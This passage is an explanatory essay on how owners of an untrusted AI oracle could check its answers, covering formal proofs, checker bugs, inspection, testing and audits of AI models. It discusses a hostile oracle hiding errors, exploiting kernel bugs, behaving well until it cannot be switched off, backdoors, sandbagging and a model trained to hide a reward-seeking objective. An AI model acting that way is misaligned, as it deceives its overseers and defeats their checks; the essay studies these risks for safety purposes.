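The force is the controversial part. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no external force, but one option in the official problem statement allows a force. Within two weeks of the announcement, three mathematicians had shown that OpenAI's method can't work without a highly contrived force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre said that the Clay problem was settled but that the main problem for the equations remained open.

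Howlett calls this a loophole that the model found and exploited. That may be too strong, because everyone could see the option, and the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to use it. Córdoba also notes that all known fluids are under some external force. Still, a correct proof of the official statement left open the question that most experts cared about, and they noticed at once because they knew the problem well. The owners of an oracle who had just written the first formal definition of a safe AGI would have much less knowledge to help them notice such a gap.

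The formal proof can also differ from the paper that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked an OpenAI model to translate into Lean an argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct one is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

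Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean version needs five, which is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. The researchers conclude that the code shows that the theorem is true but doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

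The kernel may never have checked the paper's intermediate results. This matters to anyone who uses them, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A hostile oracle could attach a valid formal proof to an explanation that contains a damaging falsehood. The oracle's owners would be safer if they treated the explanation as unchecked text, or never read it.

### Wrong axioms, wrong models and faulty checkers

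If the axioms contradict each other, a prover can derive anything from them, including 0 = 1. An oracle might also slip in an extra axiom that assumes what it is supposed to prove. An extra axiom is fairly easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, records that Anthropic's August 2026 results on the Riemann zeta function passed Comparator, a tool that checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted file and uses only permitted axioms.

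Errors in a model of the world are much harder to find. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of common processors. To save time, these processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in the processor's fast memory, and other programs can use those traces to work out secret data. Engineers might have used a model of the processor in which discarded instructions leave no trace to prove that a program keeps a password secret. Their proof would still be valid, but the program could leak the password when run on a real processor.

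Proof checking cannot reveal an error in the model, because the proof is correct relative to that model. People discover such errors through experiments, attacks or accidents. An oracle that knows more physics than its owners might discover one first and could then choose a design that is safe in their model but dangerous in reality.

The checker may also have a bug. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that a small version of its proof-writing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 13 competition problems that a much larger version couldn't. Lean users then found that proofs of this kind were incomplete and had passed because a bug in the software around the kernel kept it from reporting an error. DeepSeek had trained the model by rewarding proofs that the software accepted, so the training could reinforce any trick that worked, even if the model had no hostile intent. People can guard against this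 failure by checking the finished proof with a separate copy of the kernel, without the surrounding software.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a checker with perfect axioms and a perfect kernel is limited in what it can decide. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property. A property of behaviour depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written.

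The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always tell whether another program finishes. Suppose a program D could always tell whether another program ever prints the word "attack". For any program P, one could write a program Q that runs P without letting it print anything, then prints "attack". Q prints the word if P finishes and never prints it if P runs for ever, so D could tell whether P finishes by checking Q. This contradicts Turing's result, so D can't exist. A similar construction works for every property that Rice's theorem covers.

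The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every program. The owners of an oracle don't need one, because their checker can reject every program that comes without a valid proof of safety. The Linux operating system already applies a similar rule to small programs that users load into its core. Its verifier rejects any program unless it can establish that the program finishes and uses only permitted memory, so it also rejects some programs that would have done no harm.

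Some false rejections are unavoidable. If every program that never prints "attack" had a proof of this, a computer could decide whether any given program prints the word by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the word or a proof would turn up. But by Rice's theorem, no such method exists, so some harmless programs have no proof. This matters little to the owners as long as at least one program that does what they want has a proof. They can leave the oracle to find a design that it can prove safe.

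Bastounis and colleagues derive a related limit for translation by showing that resolving ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs finish. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the general case, here a translator that must handle every text. A translator that can refuse unclear passages, or ask the writer to clarify them, doesn't face the same limit. The owners can also avoid translation by writing the specification in the formal language themselves, although they still have to judge whether it expresses what they want.

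### Who checks the checker?

A proof is no more trustworthy than the kernel that checked it. The kernel needs a verifier, which needs its own verifier, and so on without end. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, concludes that further checks raise the probability of correctness but can never fully guarantee it. He adds that the chain typically ends with a single person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug could make it wrongly report that it is correct.

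This regress argument is sound, but it applies even to simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 83 by 97 by hand. The owners of an oracle need to know how likely an error is, and they can't estimate that from the regress alone. Yampolskiy cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of software. At those rates, a kernel of 5,000 lines would have about 12 to 250 bugs. Most would probably cause crashes or reject valid proofs, but a hostile oracle needs only one that makes the kernel accept a false statement.

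People can do a lot to reduce this risk. They can study 5,000 lines of code for years, which they can't do with ten million lines of proof. They can also run the same proof through several kernels that different teams wrote in different programming languages. If an oracle had a 1% chance of fooling each of two kernels, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling both. The chance would be higher if the teams had misunderstood the same rule. But one proof would have to exploit bugs in both kernels, which makes the oracle's task harder.

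People can also try to verify the proof checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean, and the beginnings of a proof that it is correct. Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so such a proof has to assume something stronger than the system it checks. That assumption is one more thing to trust, but mathematicians can examine it separately from the code.

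The regress therefore rules out certainty, but the probability of error can still be very low. A few independent kernels could plausibly keep the probability of error in the proof-checking step below 0.1%, which is low enough if the possible loss is a thousand times the gain. A risk of human extinction requires a far smaller probability, which nobody knows how to measure. Even then, misreading the specification seems more likely to cause disaster than an error in a kernel that several teams have tried to break.

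### What a proof costs

Formal proof has been rare in ordinary software mainly because it takes so much work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report about 8,700 lines of C code and about 200,000 lines of proof. The proof took around 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. That comes to about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

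AI has greatly reduced the time formal proofs take, at least in mathematics. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI reported that its agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, and that writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalise much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers. About two years later, in September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of the theorem, according to Lean FRO.

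We can't work out the cost of verified software directly from these figures. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations at once, so the computing bill may have been large even though the work took 17 hours. Proofs about software also tend to have a huge number of tedious cases rather than the few difficult ideas of a mathematical proof, though tedium should hinder an AI less than a person.

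An oracle that writes its own proofs would save its owners most of the work, but they would still have to write the specification and check that it describes what they want. For seL4, the proof took 200,000 lines, and the most abstract specification alone took nearly 5,000, more than half the length of the C code.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of which had formal proofs. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an unreleased model's attempts at roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians usually take months or years to review a major result, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers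 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes, so they can't keep up with such a source by reading alone.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs and about 216 have only an ordinary written argument. OpenAI warned in October that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Earlier, in August, OpenAI had published ten results in a 249-page document, with a formal proof for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

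OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release. The share with serious errors could be lower, since some of the revisions were minor, or much higher, since nobody had read most of the manuscripts closely. A kernel would reject a step with a wrong sign immediately, but only if somebody had first formalized the argument.

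Outside mathematicians have so far judged the release more as a whole than result by result. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects some of their opinions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the work to turn out to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about those without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

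The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. International Business Times reported at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

Sutherland's expectation is reasonable for a source that makes honest mistakes. It would be much less reassuring if the model were trying to get a particular false result past reviewers, because it could then put the error in the proof they were least likely to examine. The kernel's check of the formal proofs would be just as reliable, provided the kernel had no bug the model could exploit.

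People have examined the Navier–Stokes proof from September much more closely. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was technically correct, but found the 166-page paper so hard to read that they had learned very little from it. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, have since given a readable account in two papers, for which they claim no mathematical originality. The result with an external force seems secure because it has a machine-checked proof and people have started to work through the ideas.

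On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a blow-up without any external force, the problem most experts had cared about. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes their 79-page paper and its computer-checked proof. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, so outsiders couldn't repeat the whole check.

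On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the parts that Claude had worked out. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, though mathematicians have rarely been so confident in an argument that its author can't fully explain.

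Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof. A few days later, the newspaper reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported confirming that either formal statement matched the real problem. Both reports can be true if the specialists confirmed only that the code passes the kernel. Comparing the statements should be fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the conjecture takes one sentence and uses standard definitions, but a definition of a safe AGI would be long and nonstandard.

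Without a machine-checked proof, people have to rely on ordinary review. In October OpenAI also claimed to have shown that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times.

### Proofs about what an AI will do

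Some researchers want to use the same procedure to show that an AI will behave safely in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the strictest version the certificate is a formal proof, while weaker versions give a bound on the probability of harm.

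This would supply what Christiano's arbiter leaves unspecified. The oracle's owners would write the world model and the specification, and the oracle could provide an AI together with a proof about that AI. A seed AI that rewrites its own code would also need a proof that it stays friendly through every change.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world complete enough to turn a proof into a strong guarantee. For example, to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces anything harmful, its designers would need a formal definition of a harmful sequence, which would require knowing what each sequence could do in a living body. Social harm is even harder to define, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation even when they know all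 the facts of a case.

Supporters of the approach reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. Where the science is uncertain, it can include a range of possibilities, and the proof can cover all of them. The specification doesn't have to define harm in general either, if the AI has one limited job. Engineers who run an electricity grid already have good models of it and know what range voltage and frequency must stay within. An AI that controls the grid could come with a proof that it keeps them within that range.

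The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, adopted this strategy for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme's plan, published in 2024, was to develop the mathematical tools and test them in areas such as energy networks. To allow for errors in the model, software would monitor the AI while it worked and hand control to a simpler backup system if events stopped matching the model's predictions.

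That answer is good for the grid, where a departure from the model usually shows up in measurements and engineers can restore power after a failure. It is much weaker for the design of an AGI, which could affect almost anything, so the specification must cover harms beyond one limited job. The model's range of possibilities protects people only if it includes the truth, and a more capable oracle may know of an effect that its owners left out. A backup system helps only if the monitor detects the problem while the backup can still take control, and a hostile AGI would have a strong reason to match the model's predictions until it was too late for the backup to do so.

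## Inspecting a design or a program

A machine-checked proof needs a specification, and nobody has one for most of the answers people would want from an oracle. No formal statement covers everything that a battery, a medicine, an economic plan or a million lines of ordinary code should and shouldn't do. The owners can still inspect such an answer before using it, much as engineers, regulators and buyers inspect human work.

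### The question nobody asked

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a user asking a future text-generating AI for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The AI supplies a design that works. The user posts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But anyone who understands the design can easily turn it into a bomb. The AI would have said so if asked directly, but the user never thought to ask. Other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

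The user did check the generator, and it produced the promised power at the promised price. But an inspector can check a property only after somebody has listed it as something to check, and deciding what to list takes different knowledge from doing the checks. Anyone with a meter can measure a generator's output, but it is much harder to realise that a household appliance needs a review by weapons physicists.

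Refrigerator coolants are a real example. Around 1930, manufacturers began to replace toxic and flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which passed tests for both dangers. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had hidden this effect, but for more than forty years nobody had thought to check for it.

The user could have asked the AI a broader question, such as whether publishing the plans was a good idea. That would probably have been enough in Wentworth's story, where the AI answers honestly. But an untrusted oracle might reply that the fuel can never reach the density a weapon needs, and the owners would then have to judge the physics. They would still be slightly better off for having asked, because physicists could examine a definite claim about density instead of having to think of the danger themselves.

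An AI can leave out a danger without being hostile. A commenter on the scenario supposed that 99% of the people who invent such a generator notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% miss it and publish. An AI that imitates published writing would then write an article that doesn't mention the danger.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He compares an ordinary table saw with one that stops when the blade touches skin. The designers of the second saw solved the problem once, whereas the user of an ordinary saw has to avoid touching the blade on every cut. If each use of an AI carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overlooked disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster over 1,000 uses would be about 63%.

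A commenter replied that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from their mistakes, and that they could keep falling towards zero. If the risk halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be less than twice the first year's. This argument is reasonable for accidents that people survive and can correct, but weak for the fusion generator because, as Wentworth points out, nobody can take back information once it has spread. Restricting an AI to reversible actions doesn't solve this, because the AI then couldn't share information and would be of little use.

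Other commenters objected that the story is about dangerous technology reaching too many people, not about a faulty AI, and that building a bomb takes materials as well as a design. These are good reasons to doubt the story as a forecast, but the user would have been just as unprepared if the generator had slowly leaked radiation.

Yudkowsky states the difficulty more generally in item 29 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of dangers published by MIRI. People can examine an AGI's output, but they can't survey the whole world it will act on. He also imagines showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. Even if they saw every part, they couldn't work out why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

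They could, however, switch it on and feel the cold air. People can check an observable effect without understanding its cause. But they could not have listed effects for which they had no concept, such as damage to the ozone layer.

Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't foresee every effect of a plan even if it came from a human of their own ability who was trying to fool them. This argument is convincing for plans that act on the whole world, but less convincing for answers with narrow effects. For example, people can't predict the moves of the best chess programs, but they know the moves will affect only the pieces on the board.

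### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who hope to delegate research to AI expect to be able to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), calling it a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he gave everyday examples. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He accepted that there are exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

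Christiano also thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. Confirming that general relativity explains physicists' observations is far easier than inventing the theory was, and testing a finished chip is easier than building one.

Wentworth denies that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but Turing proved that no general method can check whether any given program stops.

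Christiano replied that a client can reject whatever is too hard to judge, which is also the answer to Rice's theorem. For example, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile.

That works only if the client knows that the case is doubtful. Wentworth replied that checking is hard mainly because a checker must cover every possible input, while an adversary looks for the one case that will fool both the checking procedure and the client. He thought people find it easier to review a scientific paper than to write one because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty.

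Much of this disagreement goes away once one asks what the checker is trying to show. A single example is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but to show that it has none, the checker must account for every input and every situation in which people will use it.

Checking is easiest when somebody has already pointed out a bug. For example, a banking program might approve any withdrawal no larger than the balance. A critic suggests entering a withdrawal of −500 pounds. The program approves it and subtracts −500 from the balance, which adds 500 pounds to the account. A reviewer might have missed this bug for months but can confirm it in seconds. Christiano notes that a critic can prove a bug exists by carrying out the attack, even if nobody can follow the critic's reasoning.

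Christiano also looked at results from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them. He asked for examples of real flaws that stay hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed. Christiano replied that one could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. That is a sensible test, and the evidence so far favours Christiano, although people, not a superhuman AI, wrote the contest entries.

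A whole program is much harder to check when no one has pointed out a bug. Leike says that people could not reliably evaluate an entire AI-written code base, because they are not very good at finding subtle bugs. A comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a client who receives a large piece of code from a contractor and wants to know that it does the job and has no security holes. Stating the job precisely enough for a formal check would take at least as much work as writing the code. Another commenter observed that authors can stick to methods they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever they are given.

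Christiano agrees that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, since an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the defender must search everywhere. He proposes having AI critics point out the flaws, so that people only have the easier task of checking what the critics report. But a reviewer who has confirmed and fixed every reported bug still needs some reason to think that the critics would have reported any others.

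The two sides disagree most about purchases by non-experts. Wentworth believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, from the carpet to the refrigerator, he would find it bad in some way that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Makers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows indoor air out through the hose, which draws warm air in from outside, but the buyer feels cold air coming from the machine and is satisfied.

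Choosing a refrigerator also shows why a proof might not help. According to one comment on the essay, a buyer can't write down a test for which refrigerator best serves their own long-term values. Even if an AI supplied a proof, the buyer couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about those values.

Some readers had the opposite experience with ordinary goods. One said that when he studies a popular product, he mostly discovers clever features he had missed. Another argued that hidden faults in a refrigerator are irrelevant unless building a better one would be easier than noticing the faults. It clearly would not be easier, so the refrigerator example does not refute Leike and Christiano's comparison.

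A design that would take people a thousand years to invent and a hundred years to check is easier to check than to produce, but the owners of an oracle still couldn't check it in time. They need the chance of accepting a flawed design to be low enough given the loss it could cause. Wentworth argues that a single property can keep that chance too high if it is both essential and hard to check. For an AI, his candidates include whether it deceives people strategically, whether it will build another AI, and whether, in unfamiliar situations, it will understand the word "human" as people do.

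Christiano sets a lower standard, saying that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not a very high one. Companies and courts work this way, because an employee who cheats repeatedly will probably be caught, and the company survives the frauds it misses. The same standard could be enough for a long series of small tasks given to an AI, but not for a single design whose failure nobody could reverse.

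### Reading, testing and gradual use

The inspectors can begin by reading the answer, but careful readers miss even honest mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. The proof was short, and Kempe wasn't trying to hide anything. An oracle's design would be longer, and the oracle may know which passages the inspectors are likely to skim. They could also ask for a record of every design the oracle considered and rejected, but it would be far too long to read, and the oracle would have written it too.

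Inspectors can test a design without understanding it. If 300 randomly chosen trials produce no failures, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that the failure rate under the same conditions is below 1%. This is useful evidence about accidental faults, but it gives little protection against a fault that somebody hid where the tests won't reach. For example, a program might behave badly only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

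A commenter on Wentworth's generator illustrated the same difficulty with a cockpit that has many switches. One combination reliably extends the wing flaps, so somebody writes it down as an instruction. But if another switch is in the wrong position between four and five o'clock on a Thursday, the same combination also retracts the landing gear. Testing the instruction at any other time would not reveal this.

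Volkswagen's engineers, with much less ability than a superintelligence, deceived inspectors by programming diesel cars to recognise the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the excess by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and American regulators made the deception public in 2015. Inspectors can therefore do better by making their tests hard to distinguish from real use. But a more capable AI would be better at recognising tests, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody can rely on behaviour to establish a fact that an AI is trying to hide.

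The owners can also introduce a design gradually, starting with a few copies in a place where failures would do little harm. This reveals problems the inspectors never thought to test for, if those problems appear early and at a small scale. A small trial can still miss rare harms. If a medicine seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no such injury.

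A small trial can also miss harms that take years or widespread use to appear. A one-year trial of the oracle's battery would end four years before the cells began to poison anyone. A trial of a few thousand refrigerators containing chlorofluorocarbons would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer. Even a small trial of the fusion generator might be too dangerous, since one participant could publish the plans. If the design is an AI, it may behave well for as long as people can still switch it off. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once an AI could overpower its creators, when gradual introduction can no longer help.

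### Asking for something simpler

The owners can refuse a complicated answer instead of trying harder to understand it. Many websites do this with text from their users. HTML, the language of web pages, can contain harmful instructions in so many forms that it is hard to tell whether a given page is safe. These websites therefore accept only a much simpler notation, which allows headings and links but cannot express most attacks. An oracle's owners could similarly insist on standard parts, familiar materials and short programs with a clear purpose for every line.

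Christiano's remedy of sending back anything doubtful shifts the work to the oracle. But the owners then lose any design that depends on principles they don't know, and those may be the designs they most needed an oracle to find. A simple object can also have complicated effects. A molecule of Freon-12, the best-known refrigerant, contains only five atoms, yet the chemical damages the ozone layer.

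In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), Tor Barstad proposes using programs that people can understand to check programs that they can't. He assumes that the owners have confined an AGI securely but don't trust it. They first ask it for small, specialised programs, written to be as easy as possible to verify. People read and test these programs, then use the ones they trust to inspect larger programs, which may in turn help inspect still larger ones.

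To check the battery, the owners might ask the AGI for a program that builds chemical simulators. They could read the program's code, which should be far easier to follow than the AGI's, and compare the simulators' predictions with measurements that predate the AGI. If the predictions matched, the owners would simulate the battery over five hot years. They could also ask a separate copy of the AGI whether the battery is safe, without telling it about the simulator, and see whether its answer agrees with the simulation.

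Barstad adds several ways to make cheating harder. The owners can have several AIs, and people where possible, write the same component independently and compare the results. They can prefer shorter programs, because a program that works normally but fails on chosen inputs usually needs extra instructions to recognise those inputs. They can also ask the AGI to find two programs that meet all their requirements but give different answers to the same question. Such a pair would show that the requirements are too loose. An AGI that wants to exploit the looseness might say it found no such pair, just as Christiano's genies could withhold a proof. Barstad would therefore select for AIs that reveal these gaps.

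He also suggests that an AI that reviews code should highlight suspicious lines or supply inputs that cause failures, without writing explanations that might manipulate its readers. He acknowledges that a sample input can contain text, and that directing people's attention to one place draws it away from others.

A commenter on the proposal warned that the AGI could write code that seems to do one thing and does another, or could exploit a flaw in the program that checks its work. The commenter thought such checks offer only probabilistic protection but could be valuable in combination. If three checks each missed 10% of dangerous programs, and their mistakes were independent, one dangerous program in a thousand would pass all three. But a hostile AGI would look for programs that pass all three, so this calculation overstates the protection.

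Errors can also accumulate from one stage to the next. If each new tool had a 99% chance of being sound, there would be only about a 61% chance that all the tools in a chain of fifty were sound. Barstad thinks that people who carried out the whole strategy faithfully could keep the risk well below 50%. That would be a poor figure for any ordinary technology, but it might appeal to someone who expects disaster otherwise.

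The proposal is most promising where people can test each tool against facts the AGI did not help produce. It would help much less with deciding what to check. A simulator of the battery's chemistry could reveal a poisonous gas if it modelled the gas, but a refrigerator simulator would not have shown the damage to the ozone layer unless somebody had thought to include the upper atmosphere.

### When the answer is an AI model

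An oracle might respond to a request for a safe AGI with a trained neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can be billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually. Inspectors can't read these weights as they would read code. Cryptographers have proved that, in some cases, inspectors can't rely on testing either.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays a dishonest supplier to train a model that sorts inputs into categories. The supplier can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. The paper proves that a client who can only run the model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from an honest model. It also proves that, for certain simple kinds of network, the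 client can't efficiently detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. These results assume that some mathematical problems take impractically long to solve, as the security of online banking also does.

The theorem shows what a supplier could do but doesn't establish how often it happens, and the stronger version doesn't cover today's large language models. To use the backdoor, someone who knows the key also has to provide the altered input. A confined oracle might hide that input in a later answer, so its owners would be wise to keep everything else it writes away from the new AI. They might also be able to disable a backdoor they can't find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some restricted kinds of task.

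A hidden goal that affects a model's ordinary behaviour should be easier to discover than a backdoor with a secret key. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game Anthropic used to test this. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

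Four other teams then had three days to discover what was wrong. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, but the result suggests that inspectors should demand more than a chance to talk to the model. An oracle's owners would have the weights, since they need them to run the model. Unless they trained the model themselves, they would have to trust the oracle's claim that the training data was genuine.

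Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. An audit that is easy to repeat is useful even if most attempts fail, as long as people can confirm a correct finding.

Anthropic's original game may have been relatively easy, because its model had learned about reward models from documents. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned from demonstrations, and additional training against confessing made models even harder to audit.

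Auditors did worse against a team that was trying to defeat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised at Britain's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability in certain conditions. The other team could not reliably tell which ones did. Tests of behaviour failed because the deceptive models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training, with as little as one correct demonstration of the task, consistently brought out the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

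## How well people judge, alone and with AI help

When the owners of an oracle can't prove an answer safe or test it thoroughly, a person has to check it by weighing the arguments for and against using it. People accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and experiments can measure how often. If the possible loss is a thousand times the gain, using the oracle is worthwhile only if at most about one in every thousand answers the owners accept is unsafe.

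### Advice from a stronger player

Chess programs are far stronger than any person, so chess offers a safe way to study advice from a superior intelligence. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a player an adviser much stronger than both the player and the opponent. A random draw decides whether the adviser wants the player to win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The experiment would show whether players can do better by choosing which advice to follow than by ignoring all of it.

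A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good but fail several moves later, because the player would soon stop listening if it suggested blunders. Finding such moves requires some understanding of how people see the board. A friendly adviser may have to choose moves that are strong and also look strong to the player, because the best move may look absurd to a weaker player, and a hostile adviser can repeat any assurance that a friendly one gives.

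Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when good advice is a reason to trust the adviser. A player opens two of many doors and gets advice before each choice. Suppose one door hides £1,000, another hides £100, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly adviser points to the £1,000 first. A hostile adviser wouldn't, because that would give away £1,000 for a chance to withhold £100. A player who finds the £1,000 can therefore trust the next piece of advice. This changes if another door hides a trap that costs the player £10,000, but only if opened second. A hostile adviser would then give away £1,000 to lead the player into the trap, so good advice about the first door no longer shows that the adviser is friendly.

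The owners of an oracle are in the same position as someone playing the game with the trap. If the oracle has given them ten excellent medicines, they know it can design medicines. But a hostile oracle would also have given them excellent medicines if it expected them to ask for an AGI next.

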